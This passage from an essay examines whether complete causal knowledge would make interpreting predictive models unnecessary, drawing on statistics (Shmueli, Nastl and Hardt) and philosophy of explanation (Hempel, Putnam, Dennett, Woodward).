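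One of his cases is the 2012 US presidential election. Several poll aggregators correctly predicted the winner in every state and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of Barack Obama's national vote share. On election morning, bookmakers still gave Mitt Romney about an 18% chance, and a futures market gave him about 28%. The predictions took skill, because pollsters had to reweight samples that contained too many women or too few people without landlines, and the aggregators had to decide which polls to trust more. But the predictions explain Obama's victory only in the trivial sense that most voters intended to vote for him.

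Political scientists who wanted a deeper explanation built models from "fundamentals" such as economic growth and incumbency. The best of these miss the incumbent party's vote share by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, or about 5 points on the gap between the candidates, and they often get the winner wrong. The models also differ in the causes they include. One uses GDP growth and presidential approval, another uses disposable income and military deaths abroad, and with fewer than 20 usable elections there is little hope of telling which is right. Northcott concludes that these models neither predict nor explain, because nobody has good reason to believe that the causes they include are the real ones.

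His other case threatens the replacement argument more, because the relevant physics is centuries old. Weather forecasters start from Newtonian equations for the movement of air. By the 2010s, seven-day forecasts were as reliable as three-day forecasts had been 20 years earlier. More data and computing power contributed to this, as did adjustments that forecasters chose by trial and error, but improvements in the basic theory did not. When a more realistic treatment of mountains made the model's winds too strong at some latitudes, forecasters doubled a height parameter and kept the less realistic version. They also left the exchange of heat between ocean and atmosphere out of one model, despite theoretical reasons to include it, because including it made the results slightly worse.

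So forecasters who knew the laws did better by departing from them. However, the laws are only a small part of a full causal model of the weather. The forecasting model that Northcott describes divided the atmosphere into squares 20 km wide, and many clouds and mountain slopes are smaller than that. An adjustment that is wrong about mountains can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model, which is presumably why the effects of such adjustments are so hard to foresee. A complete and correct model would have no errors to compensate for. (Whether anyone could run it in time is a separate matter.)

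Poll aggregators succeed for a different reason. A poll is mostly an effect of people's voting intentions and hardly influences them, much as a medical test result is an effect of disease. Effects can be excellent predictors, and a forecaster who used only the causes of an election result would have to ignore the polls. But a full causal model of an election would include how voters respond to pollsters, so someone who had it could use the polls too.

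Northcott also holds that there can be no explanation without empirical success. A causal explanation has to identify causes that are present, and only some success with data, whether in forecasting, accounting for the past or experiments, can justify the claim that it does. This point concerns how people come to know that a causal model is right, while the replacement argument starts from the premise that they already know.

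### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, distinguish decisions that require knowing an action's effect from decisions that require only a forecast. In their example, a policymaker considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work only needs to know how likely rain is.

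To express the difference formally, let $D$ be the decision, $Y$ the outcome and $\Pi(D, Y)$ the payoff. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

$$\frac{d\Pi}{dD} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial D}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial D}}_{\text{causation}}.$$

The part labelled "prediction" is what the decision is worth when the outcome stays as it is. It depends on $Y$, so the decision-maker has to forecast $Y$. The part labelled "causation" is what she gains by changing the outcome, and it depends on the effect $\partial Y / \partial D$. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather, so its causal part is zero. If getting wet is five times as bad as carrying the umbrella, she should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, whatever the cause of the rain. A rain dance takes the same effort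 in any weather, so all its possible benefit is in the causal part.

Many decisions, like whether to carry an umbrella, depend on predicting something they are not meant to change. Kleinberg and colleagues give the health policy example of joint replacement. The operation brings months of pain and recovery before it brings relief, so it is a poor choice for a patient who will soon die of something else. Deciding whom to operate on therefore depends on predicting survival, which the operation is not meant to affect.

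The umbrella decision does involve some causal knowledge, because it assumes that umbrellas keep people dry. The formula puts that knowledge into the payoff function, which the decision-maker is assumed to have already. Such assumptions can be harder to justify outside toy examples. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues apply the approach to judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. They report that following a predictor's rankings could reduce both crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. But they warn that such gains depend on "constructing unbiased decision counterfactuals". A predictor may recommend releasing someone whom the judge jailed, and nobody has observed what that person would have done if released. The judge needs a forecast of crime given do(release), and the records of people whom judges chose to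 release may be a biased guide to it.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that some decisions require no knowledge of what causes the outcome, so people without that knowledge have a reason to build a predictor. But someone with a full causal model of the weather that included the clouds could compute the chance of rain given the clouds, which is an observational probability. Forecasting outcomes and estimating effects are different tasks, though a person may be able to do both with the same model.

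### What a good predictive model leaves out

The reverse does not hold. Thomas Lumley, a statistician, takes up a claim from social media in his note *Are predictive models enough?* of April 2026: a good predictive model provides every conditional distribution anyone could want, so nobody needs special methods for causal inference. He thinks there is something to this. Given enough data and a good model of every variable given all the others, one does have all the information that goes into an estimate of a treatment's effect. What one lacks is the knowledge of how to put it together. The effect of a treatment $T$ on an outcome $Y$ is

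$$E[Y \mid do(T=1)] - E[Y \mid do(T=0)],$$

and in general neither the plain difference between treated and untreated people nor the difference after controlling for every other variable is equal to it. The right calculation controls for the appropriate variables, and to know which those are one needs causal knowledge.

In the example of exposure, disease and test, 26% of exposed people test positive, compared with 14% of the others, so the effect of the hazard on testing positive is 12 percentage points. If an analyst controls for disease, the difference disappears, because 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people test positive whether or not they were exposed. A perfect predictive model would give both results, but the graph shows that controlling for disease is a mistake here, since the hazard changes the test result only by making people ill. Lumley came across a real example through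 his local newspaper. Researchers who wanted the effect of perfluoroalkyl chemicals on heart disease had controlled for blood pressure, cholesterol, blood glucose and weight, all of which are plausible steps between the chemicals and the disease.

He mentions two other benefits of causal theory. It can show that answering a question requires a variable nobody has measured, whereas people who build predictors tend to work with whatever inputs they have. It can also show that part of the modelling is unnecessary. In a randomised trial, for example, researchers can estimate a treatment's effect without correctly modelling how patients' other characteristics influence the outcome.

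### Why a true model can predict worse than a false one

In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), the statistician Galit Shmueli claims that a true model can predict worse than a false one. She distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses data to test causal theories, from predictive modelling, which uses data to forecast new cases. Researchers in many fields assume that a model that explains well must also predict well, and they seldom check. She and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those had properly built or tested a predictive model.

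One of her reasons for separating the two aims is mathematical. Suppose a researcher fits a model $\hat f$ to a random sample and uses it to predict the outcome $Y$ of a new case with inputs $x$. If $f(x)$ is the true average outcome for such cases, the expected squared error is

$$E[(Y-\hat f(x))^2] = \underbrace{\text{Var}(Y)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\left(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E\left[\left(\hat f(x)-E[\hat f(x)]\right)^2\right]}_{\text{estimation variance}}.$$

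Noise is the variation among cases with the same inputs, and it remains even if the model is perfect. Squared bias comes from using the wrong form of model, such as one that omits a cause. Estimation variance arises because a different sample would have given somewhat different coefficients. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, so that the fitted model represents the theory correctly. A forecaster wants the smallest total error and will accept some bias in return for a larger reduction in variance.

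The trade is easy to see in a regression with two inputs. Let the truth be

$$Y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

with noise variance $\sigma^2 = 4$ and a second coefficient of $\beta_2 = 0.3$. The inputs both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One forecaster fits the true model with both inputs, while another fits a reduced model that wrongly leaves out $x_2$. Both then predict new outcomes at the same inputs that they observed in their sample of $n$ cases.

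The noise of 4 is the same for both models, so only the remaining error matters. A regression of this kind with the right inputs has an estimation variance, averaged over the observed inputs, of $\sigma^2/n$ per coefficient. The true model has two coefficients and no bias, so its estimation error is $8/n$. The reduced model has an estimation variance of only $4/n$, but it also has some bias. Because the inputs are correlated, $x_1$ can partly stand in for $x_2$, leaving only $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ of the variance of $x_2$ unexplained. The average squared bias is therefore $0.3^2 \times 0.36 = 0.0324$.

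| Average error in addition to the noise | True model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | 0.16 | 0.112 |
| 200 cases | 0.04 | 0.052 |
| Coefficients already known | 0 | 0.032 |

With 50 cases the false model predicts better. With 200, the true model does. They break even at about 123 cases, where the $4/n$ that the reduced model saves in variance equals its squared bias. Shmueli gives the general condition for a linear regression: leaving out $q$ inputs lowers the expected error when

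$$q\sigma^2 > \beta_2' X_2'(I-H_1)X_2\beta_2.$$

The right-hand side measures how much the omitted inputs $X_2$ contribute to the outcome beyond what the retained inputs can reproduce. (The matrix $H_1$ projects onto the retained inputs.) Here the condition reduces to $4 > 0.0324n$. Omitting a true cause is thus more likely to help when the data are noisy, the cause is weak, the inputs are highly correlated or the sample is small. The benefit in this example is small, since at 50 cases omitting the cause lowers the total error only from 4.16 to 4.112, or about 1%.

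Only the last row of the table bears on perfect knowledge. A forecaster who knows the coefficients has nothing to estimate, so the true model's estimation variance is zero and its advantage no longer depends on the number of cases. The reduced model is still biased, even with the best possible coefficient on $x_1$. Shmueli's result therefore applies to people who know which variables matter, and perhaps the form of the equation, but must estimate the coefficients from a sample. It shows that knowing the causal graph doesn't guarantee a good predictor, but it gives no reason to doubt that a full causal model, including the coefficients, would predict as well as anything could from the same inputs.

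Shmueli's more basic reason for separating explanation from prediction is that data measure the subject of a theory imperfectly. Theories are often about things that nobody can measure directly, such as trust or the perceived usefulness of a website, so researchers use questionnaire answers instead. A theory that is true of trust may predict those answers badly. Using the theory for prediction would also require knowing how trust and the other causes produce the answers, which a full causal model that covered the questionnaire would have to include.

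### Causes, effects and changing conditions

Causes may also make a poor set of inputs, even in large samples, because they leave out informative effects. In the example of exposure, disease and test, a forecaster who uses only causes must ignore the test result. The forecaster therefore gives every exposed person a 20% risk of disease, even those whose positive test puts it at 69.2%. As long as nothing changes, ignoring the test can only make the predictions worse.

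The usual reason for relying on causes is that conditions change. Causal models assume the invariance of causal mechanisms, which means that the probabilities of an outcome given all its direct causes stay the same when someone intervenes on any variable other than the outcome. Suppose the hospital switches to a test that still detects 90% of illness but is positive for 50% of healthy people, up from 10%. Of 3,000 exposed people, 540 of the 600 ill and 1,200 of the 2,400 healthy now test positive. An exposed person with a positive result therefore has a 31% chance of being ill, but a predictor trained on the old test still gives 69.2%. The risk given exposure alone is still 20%.

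Averaged over the whole population, the squared errors are as follows.

| Predictor | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Exposure and test result, trained on the old test | 0.047 | 0.121 |
| Full causal model, updated for the new test | 0.047 | 0.075 |

After the change, the predictor that uses both inputs does worse than assigning everybody the population's average risk of 9.5%, which would give an error of 0.086. But the false positive rate has to rise a long way, from 10% to roughly 28%, before the exposure-only predictor is more accurate.

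A general theorem underlies this. If a predictor uses all the direct causes of an outcome, and conditions change only through interventions on the inputs, then no other predictor has a lower worst-case error across all such interventions. Another predictor may still do better under the changes that actually happen, which may be mild.

### A test on sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used real data to examine how often conditions change enough for causes to be the better inputs. They assembled 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, meaning different groups or settings, so one can train a model in some domains and test it in another. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are racial groups.

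Using published research and expert advice, the researchers labelled an input "causal" if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to influence it. A wider "arguably causal" set added plausible causes and inputs where influence may run both ways. They labelled effects of the outcome "anti-causal". For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causal, obesity and diet as arguably causal, and high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of inputs, about 42,000 models in all, and compared the best.

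Models with all the inputs were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error, both in the domains where they were trained and in new ones. Their accuracy fell no more in new domains than that of models with only causal inputs, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. In seven tasks, the models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. In the five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. Algorithms designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than standard models with the arguably causal inputs.

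The size of the gap varies widely by task. In the diabetes task, accuracy in the new domain is between roughly 82.5% and 83.5% whichever inputs the models use, while in the income task it ranges from about 60% to 80%. Some of the comparisons are also uneven. For predicting death in hospital, Nastl and Hardt were willing to call only five of their 7,491 inputs causal, so it would have been surprising if models using only those five had predicted better than models using all of them.

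They tested whether mistakes in labeling inputs as causal could explain the result by removing or adding one input at a time and by trying 500 random sets of inputs per task. Almost none of these sets did better than using all the inputs. The exception was in a task about predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where models did better in a new domain without the input that records the skill being tested. That input is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't support the case for relying on causal inputs.

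Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theorem, but they doubt that its assumptions often hold in data of this kind. They point out that social scientists don't expect causal relationships to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. They also offer a simple explanation of their result. If two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, with the same risk for each kind, then the best predictor in one is also the best in the other, and it uses every informative input.

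Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the result is unsurprising given which relationships changed between domains. They examined the three datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the non-causal inputs had almost the same relationship to the outcome in every domain, so a model could rely on them anywhere. For several inputs labelled as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, the relationship changed considerably. They argue that a true causal mechanism shouldn't change in this way, so either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were interfering.

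The finding about stable non-causal inputs is a convincing explanation. It fits the hospital example, where test results are a better guide than exposure until the test changes a great deal. The complaint about the labels is a weaker defence than it may seem, because Nastl and Hardt based their labels on the best available research, and a forecaster who wanted to use causal inputs would have little else to go on.

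Machlanski and colleagues also simulate data in which the ranking flips and the model with only the causal input predicts better. The outcome depends on one causal input and several non-causal ones, and its relationship with every non-causal input changes sign in the new domain. But the equation that generates the outcome includes the "non-causal" inputs, so they would be causes if the equation were read as a mechanism. The simulation shows that relying on relationships that are about to reverse is risky, though nothing in its equation makes non-causal relationships more likely to reverse than causal ones.

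### Studies in which causal constraints helped

Better evidence for causal inputs comes from simulated interventions. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated an observational study of lung cancer with data on smoking, diet and lung volume. Lung volume is a common effect of other variables in the simulation, and including it distorts the estimated effect of smoking. They trained three kinds of model, each with and without lung volume as an input. The models with lung volume predicted better on new data from the same study, but those without it predicted better in a simulated randomised trial, where the correlations between the inputs were different.

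Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, found much the same with an invented factory. Larger batches need more workers and more energy, so the number of workers predicts energy use well without affecting it. He trained ordinary models on all the variables. For the causal versions, he fitted a separate function for each variable that has causes in the causal graph, using only its direct causes as inputs. Neither approach was consistently better on ordinary test data. He then asked how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. With the ordinary models, only the batch size changed, while the causal versions also updated the variables that depend on it in the graph, including the number of workers.

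On this question, the best ordinary model was off by 8.7% of total energy use, and the best causal model by 0.3%. The ordinary version of symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula that fits the data, had an error of 0.7% on test data but 42% under the intervention. Its formula, which used the number of workers, was simple enough for anyone to read but would have badly misled a manager.

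His second experiment, on four published benchmark datasets that also had known graphs, was less encouraging. The ordinary models were usually slightly better at plain prediction, and every causal model beat its ordinary counterpart under interventions. But the causal models' typical error under interventions was still 104% to 109% of the size of the true values, compared with 112% to 116% for the ordinary models. Always predicting zero would give an error of 100%. So the correct graph reduced the error, but the functions the models had learned were still of little use for these interventions.

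Both studies supplied the correct causal structure. Zapata Gonzalez calls this an important limitation, because in practice nobody can fully verify a graph. Having the correct structure probably explains much of the contrast with Nastl and Hardt, who had real data, imperfect labels and no interventions. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest that causal methods might help with one real task, predicting pneumonia deaths among patients treated outside hospital, because asthma patients there would no longer get the intensive care that made them look safe.

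### From partial to perfect causal knowledge

In all these studies, the researchers used causal knowledge to choose a model's inputs and, in the factory example, to decide the order in which to apply several fitted functions. They learned the rest from data. Such causal knowledge helps when it is correct and somebody intervenes, or when other relationships change a lot. In stable conditions it tends to make predictions worse, because it leads people to discard effects that help predict their cause, as blood pressure does for diabetes.

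Someone with a full causal model would have no reason to discard anything. The model contains the mechanisms by which diabetes raises blood pressure, so its user can reason back from high blood pressure to diabetes. It also contains the numerical values, so a small sample doesn't make its predictions worse. In the hospital example, if someone has entered the new false positive rate, the model has the lowest error of the three predictors after the test changes, because it still uses some information from the less reliable test.

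Experiments with real data probably can't test perfect causal knowledge, because nobody has such knowledge of diabetes or incomes. In a simulation, the experimenter does have it. Zapata Gonzalez wrote the equations for his simulated factory and used them to compute the true energy consumption under the intervention. He judged the other models against this result, so testing the full causal model too would have been uninformative.

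The evidence that causal models predict badly does not refute the replacement argument, because all of it concerns people who know only some of the causes or have to estimate their strength. The premise about ignorance is harder to defend, because the EPA's chemists knew how to find chlorine in a spectrum, and the agency still had good reason to want a machine that could do it faster.

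## The case that knowing every cause would still leave something to explain

Even if someone with complete causal knowledge could predict everything, the replacement argument also requires that they would have nothing left to interpret. Several philosophers would deny this. On their view, a person could know every cause of an event, down to the last particle, and still not have explained it. That person might then need to interpret the causal knowledge itself rather than an opaque predictor.

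### Laplace's intelligence and the symmetry thesis

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all these data. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Laplace mainly used it as a contrast to humans, who know much less and so need probabilities.

According to the most influential theory of explanation of the mid-twentieth century, this intelligence could also explain everything. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and facts about the prior conditions. A prediction has the same form, except that one makes the deduction before learning of the event. Any adequate explanation could therefore have served as a prediction, and vice versa, which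 is known as the symmetry thesis.

Philosophers soon found counterexamples. If a storm follows whenever a barometer falls sharply, then a sharp fall allows us to deduce that a storm is coming. But the barometer doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The flagpole is a similar case. A pole of height $h$, with the sun at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length

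$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}.$$

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Given the sun's angle $\theta$, we can deduce the shadow's length $s$ from the pole's height $h$, or the height from the shadow, since $h = s\tan\theta$. But the height explains the shadow's length, and not the other way round.

We can also explain some events that we couldn't have predicted. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never get it. Syphilis helps explain why a patient has paresis, though no doctor could have predicted the paresis from it. Hempel continued to defend the claim that every explanation is a potential prediction, but he came to regard it as an open question whether every prediction is a potential explanation.

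These cases refute the symmetry thesis but not the replacement argument, because a full causal model contains the information that each deduction lacks. It includes the fact that sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, while waiting until evening lengthens the shadow without changing the pole. It also includes the fact that forcing the barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm. For paresis, its background factors would include whatever distinguishes the few patients who develop it from the rest.

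Laplace's intelligence could deduce today's events from tomorrow's, because the laws of Newtonian mechanics work as well backwards as forwards. Even with the complete state of the world, such laws do not by themselves distinguish causes from effects, as the one-way mechanisms of a structural causal model (SCM) do. So "perfect causal knowledge" arguably means more than what Laplace described.

Machine learning has produced a newer case of prediction without explanation. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, discuss AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had struggled with this problem for decades, and AlphaFold2's predictions overlapped with experimentally determined structures by around 90%. But it does not explain how proteins fold, a complaint made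 by Greg Bowman, who directs the simulation project Folding@home. Boge and colleagues add that how the network itself works also needs explaining.

Complete knowledge of the physics of folding would at least partly answer Bowman's complaint. A biologist could then follow every atom of a protein as it folded, but she might still ask which features of the sequence give the protein its shape, and whether a similar sequence would have produced the same one. Hilary Putnam thought that following the particles would not answer such questions.

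### Putnam's peg

A board has a round hole 1 inch in diameter and a square hole 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam explains this by the rigidity, shapes and sizes of the peg and board. The peg is narrower than the square hole, but at about 1.33 inches from corner to corner it is too wide for the round one. In principle, one could also deduce the result from the positions of all the particles in the peg and board and the forces between them. Putnam denies that this deduction would explain anything.

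According to Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism*, Putnam's reason is that an explanation has to bring out the relevant features of a situation and not bury them in irrelevant information. The particle account includes every fact about this peg and gets the prediction right, but it doesn't separate the facts that matter from those that don't. Someone who had only deduced what happens to this peg from its particles would not know that any rigid cube with sides between about 0.71 and 1 inch would go through the square hole and not the round one, whether it was made of wood or steel.

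Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. It would be a mistake to say that the peg fits because it is green, since its colour has no influence on whether it fits. The particles do influence this, and although Putnam may find their arrangement uninteresting, other people may have good reasons to be interested in it.

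Sober concludes that a counterfactual test cannot show that the peg's dimensions caused it to go through only the square hole and that its particles did not. Someone defending Putnam might count a feature as irrelevant if the result would have been the same without it. If the peg had had different particles but the same dimensions, it would still have gone through only the square hole, just as it would have if it hadn't been green. But to show that the dimensions, unlike the particles, are relevant, one would also have to change the dimensions while holding the particles fixed, which is impossible because the arrangement of the particles determines the dimensions.

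He also points out that to find out why smoking causes cancer, scientists look for the particular carcinogens in the smoke. Even if different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, the chemistry still helps explain why people get cancer. This seems right, and it's hard to see how Putnam could maintain that the details explain nothing.

But Putnam says he does not care whether one calls the particle story a non-explanation or merely a "terrible" explanation. His point is that the geometrical explanation is better, and not just more to our taste, because it is more general and would still hold if the assumptions changed slightly. Sober grants for the sake of argument that it is more general, but he answers that science also looks for laws relating the small-scale details, so the aim of finding laws does not favour the geometrical explanation.

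Someone with a full causal model of pegs and boards could repeat the particle deduction for a steel peg or a smaller one and get the right answer every time. They would still have to notice what the successful pegs had in common. So the deduction does leave something out, but less than Putnam suggests when he talks of non-explanation.

Putnam's second argument was about societies. Whether a society is capitalist depends on conditions that are accidental from the point of view of physics, so he thought nobody could deduce the laws of capitalism from physics alone. Lugg answers that the same is true of much simpler cases. The pressure of a gas depends on facts about its container. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow, approximately, from Newton's only if the central mass is much larger than the others and all the masses are far apart. Even the peg's behaviour does not follow from the laws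 of particle physics without a description of that peg. Putnam's second argument therefore applies to someone who knows only the laws, but not to someone who also knows the complete state, because that state includes all the accidental conditions.

### Dennett's Martians

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that knowing every cause of human behaviour would still leave something to explain. He distinguishes three strategies for prediction. From the physical stance, one predicts using physics. From the design stance, one assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do, as when people predict that an alarm clock will ring at the time shown on its dial without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

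The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that beings much cleverer than us might not need to predict behavior from design or from beliefs and desires. Dennett imagines them as Martians who are "Laplacean super-physicists". They see Wall Street's brokers and bids as clouds of particles, and they can predict days ahead which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. They never think of anyone as believing or wanting anything. If they can predict us without the idea of belief, perhaps that idea is only an aid for observers as limited as we are.

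Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict the exact movements of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. The market would have gone on in much the same way if he had placed the order with any of indefinitely many other movements, or if someone else had placed it. Martians who do not see this have missed a pattern that supports predictions. Dennett compares them to someone who hasn't understood an engine because they don't realise that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

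He adds a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone in her kitchen and says, in effect, that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

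Dennett admits that the story has a flaw: a Martian who bets against a human already treats the human as someone with beliefs and a desire to win. He considers fixing this by having the human disguise himself as a Martian, but he thinks the flaw is instructive because it shows that beings who observe, theorise and communicate must treat themselves and one another as having beliefs. So the Martians must have the concept of belief, even if they don't apply it to us.

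How much the Martians are missing depends on what else they can compute. Dennett's Martians can predict what *will* happen. With a full causal model, they could also work out what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand, and they would find that the market was unaffected. They could repeat this for a million variations and know the outcome of each, but they would have no variable such as "orders 500 shares" under which to group them.

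Dennett insists that the pattern is there whether or not anyone looks for it, because there is a fact about how well the intentional stance would work if someone adopted it. He also allows that two different interpretations of the same person might work about equally well. If so, even beings who knew every physical fact and looked for the pattern might find more than one.

### The pigeon and the right level of detail

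The philosopher James Woodward gives the most precise account of the point Putnam and Dennett were trying to make. A researcher trains a pigeon to peck at red targets, then shows it a scarlet card, and it pecks. Did it peck because the card was scarlet or because it was red?

*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) starts from a minimal condition for causation. In given background circumstances, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention changes $Y$ by changing the value of $X$.

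| Card | Scarlet? | Red? | Does the pigeon peck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | yes | yes | yes |
| Crimson | no | yes | yes |
| Blue | no | no | no |
| Green | no | no | no |

Replacing the scarlet card with the blue one stops the pecking, so being scarlet meets the condition. So does being red. But someone who knows only that a card is not scarlet can't tell whether the pigeon will peck, since it pecks at crimson and ignores blue. Someone who knows whether the card is red can tell in all four cases. Woodward calls this virtue proportionality: a causal claim is proportional to the extent that it fully captures the conditions under which the effect varies. (On a stricter definition, which requires all interventions from one value to the other to have the same result, "scarlet" would not count as a cause at all. Woodward thinks that neither definition is clearly more correct.)

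His further idea is conditional irrelevance. In the summary given by *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, lower-level details are relevant by themselves, but some become irrelevant given the higher-level facts. The shade of the card affects the pigeon, but once we know that the card is red, learning which shade of red makes no difference.

One can write this as a condition. Let $M$ be the detailed variable, such as the exact shade, and let $g$ be a rule that assigns each detailed value to a higher-level one, such as "red". The details are irrelevant given the higher level if, for any two values $m$ and $m'$ with $g(m) = g(m')$,

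$$P(Y \mid do(M=m)) = P(Y \mid do(M=m')).$$

The broker's finger movements satisfy this condition, at least approximately, when the rule groups together all the ways of ordering the same shares and $Y$ is what the market does next. The condition also avoids the impossible test that Sober found in the peg example. Testing it means comparing different arrangements of particles that give the peg the same dimensions, so nobody has to change the dimensions while keeping the particles in place.

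Whether a rule meets the condition is a fact about the world, and we can determine it from a full causal model that includes $M$ and $Y$. This helps the replacement argument, because it means we can use causal knowledge to separate relevant from irrelevant details. But the condition only tests rules that someone has already proposed, and it doesn't pick out one rule as the best.

Franklin-Hall (2016) presses this last difficulty in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, arguing that the interventionist's criteria recommend explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. The four cards illustrate both dangers. A variable that records the exact shade gets every row of the table right, and it also lets us answer questions about what would happen with crimson instead of scarlet. That counts in its favour on the measure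 Gebharter (2023) adopts in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, where a generalisation has more explanatory power if we can use it to answer a wider range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. At the other extreme, we could sort the cards into those that make the pigeon peck and those that don't. This grouping is perfectly proportional, but it explains nothing, because it tells us only that the pigeon pecked when it saw a card of the kind that makes it peck.

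"Red" and "makes the pigeon peck" pick out the same two cards. They presumably differ in that one can recognise a red card without testing it on the pigeon, and redness also affects other outcomes, such as what a camera records. If so, a good higher-level variable makes the details irrelevant to many outcomes, not just one. This narrows the choice, but someone still has to decide which outcomes to consider.

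Woodward replies differently to the objection that detailed physics always answers more questions. He thinks an explanation answers a question only if it displays the answer, and that being able to derive the answer in principle isn't enough. Richard Feynman had helped create the theory of how electrons behave, but he said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. Even if superconductivity could be derived from that theory, nobody did so until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, who won a Nobel Prize for their explanation.

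Feynman's case shows that having the fundamental laws is different from having an explanation, but it is less clear that the case applies to Laplace's intelligence, which could carry out every derivation. Woodward himself says that a derivation can count as displayed even if no human can follow it. By that standard, an intelligence that wrote out the particle-level derivation of a share price would have explained the price, even if the result were useless to an investor.

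### Which causes answer the question

Even at a single level, most events have many causes. A car skids off the road because it is raining and its tyres are bald. Tim Miller's 2019 review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, emphasises that people rarely want a complete list of causes. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes, chosen to suit the question.

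*Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron 2023) also treats causal understanding as contrastive. It discusses what made a machine learning model give one output rather than another, but the point applies to a patient too. The woman in the running example is ill, lives near the hazard, and is of the type that falls ill only if exposed. Her colleague also lives near the hazard but is of the type that never falls ill, while her sister is of the same type as she is but lives far away. The woman's susceptibility explains why she fell ill when her colleague didn't, and her exposure explains why she fell ill when her sister didn't. The full causal model and the complete state contain both facts, but neither answer is more correct than the other until somebody chooses the comparison.

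Selection of this kind does not make explanation a matter of taste. Baron separates real understanding from the feeling of it, which people can get from a satisfying but false story. Real understanding requires true beliefs about causes, but he notes that philosophers disagree about whether such beliefs are enough. Some also require an account of how the causes led to the effect, and others require an ability to draw inferences from it. A full causal model supplies the account but can't supply the ability, which belongs to the person using the model.

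Karimi holds that even a perfect structural causal model of pixels would need translating before it helped anyone. He thinks there is no single correct way to divide the world into variables, and that an explanation should cover only the part of the full model that its audience can understand and act on. His sufficiency theorem is consistent with this advice, because his definition of a complete answer doesn't mention an audience.

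He also reports the criticism that some questions people ask are hard to put to an SCM, such as what would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently. With a full causal model, one could answer every question about its variables, but "what a reasonable person would have done" may not be one of those variables.

### Whether perfect causal knowledge already includes the higher level

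A defender of the replacement argument can accept nearly all of this, because redness, rigidity and the placing of an order are causes too. On Woodward's minimal condition, "the red card caused the pecking" and "the scarlet card caused the pecking" are both true, so anyone who knew every causal truth would know both. They would also know which details are irrelevant given which higher-level facts. Putnam and Dennett may therefore have described someone who knows only the smallest causes, rather than someone who knows all the causes and still lacks an explanation.

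The defender can deal with the selection of causes in the same way. What a person wants to know and which words they will understand are facts about that person. Laplace's intelligence would know these facts too, and could predict which answer would satisfy the woman's doctor.

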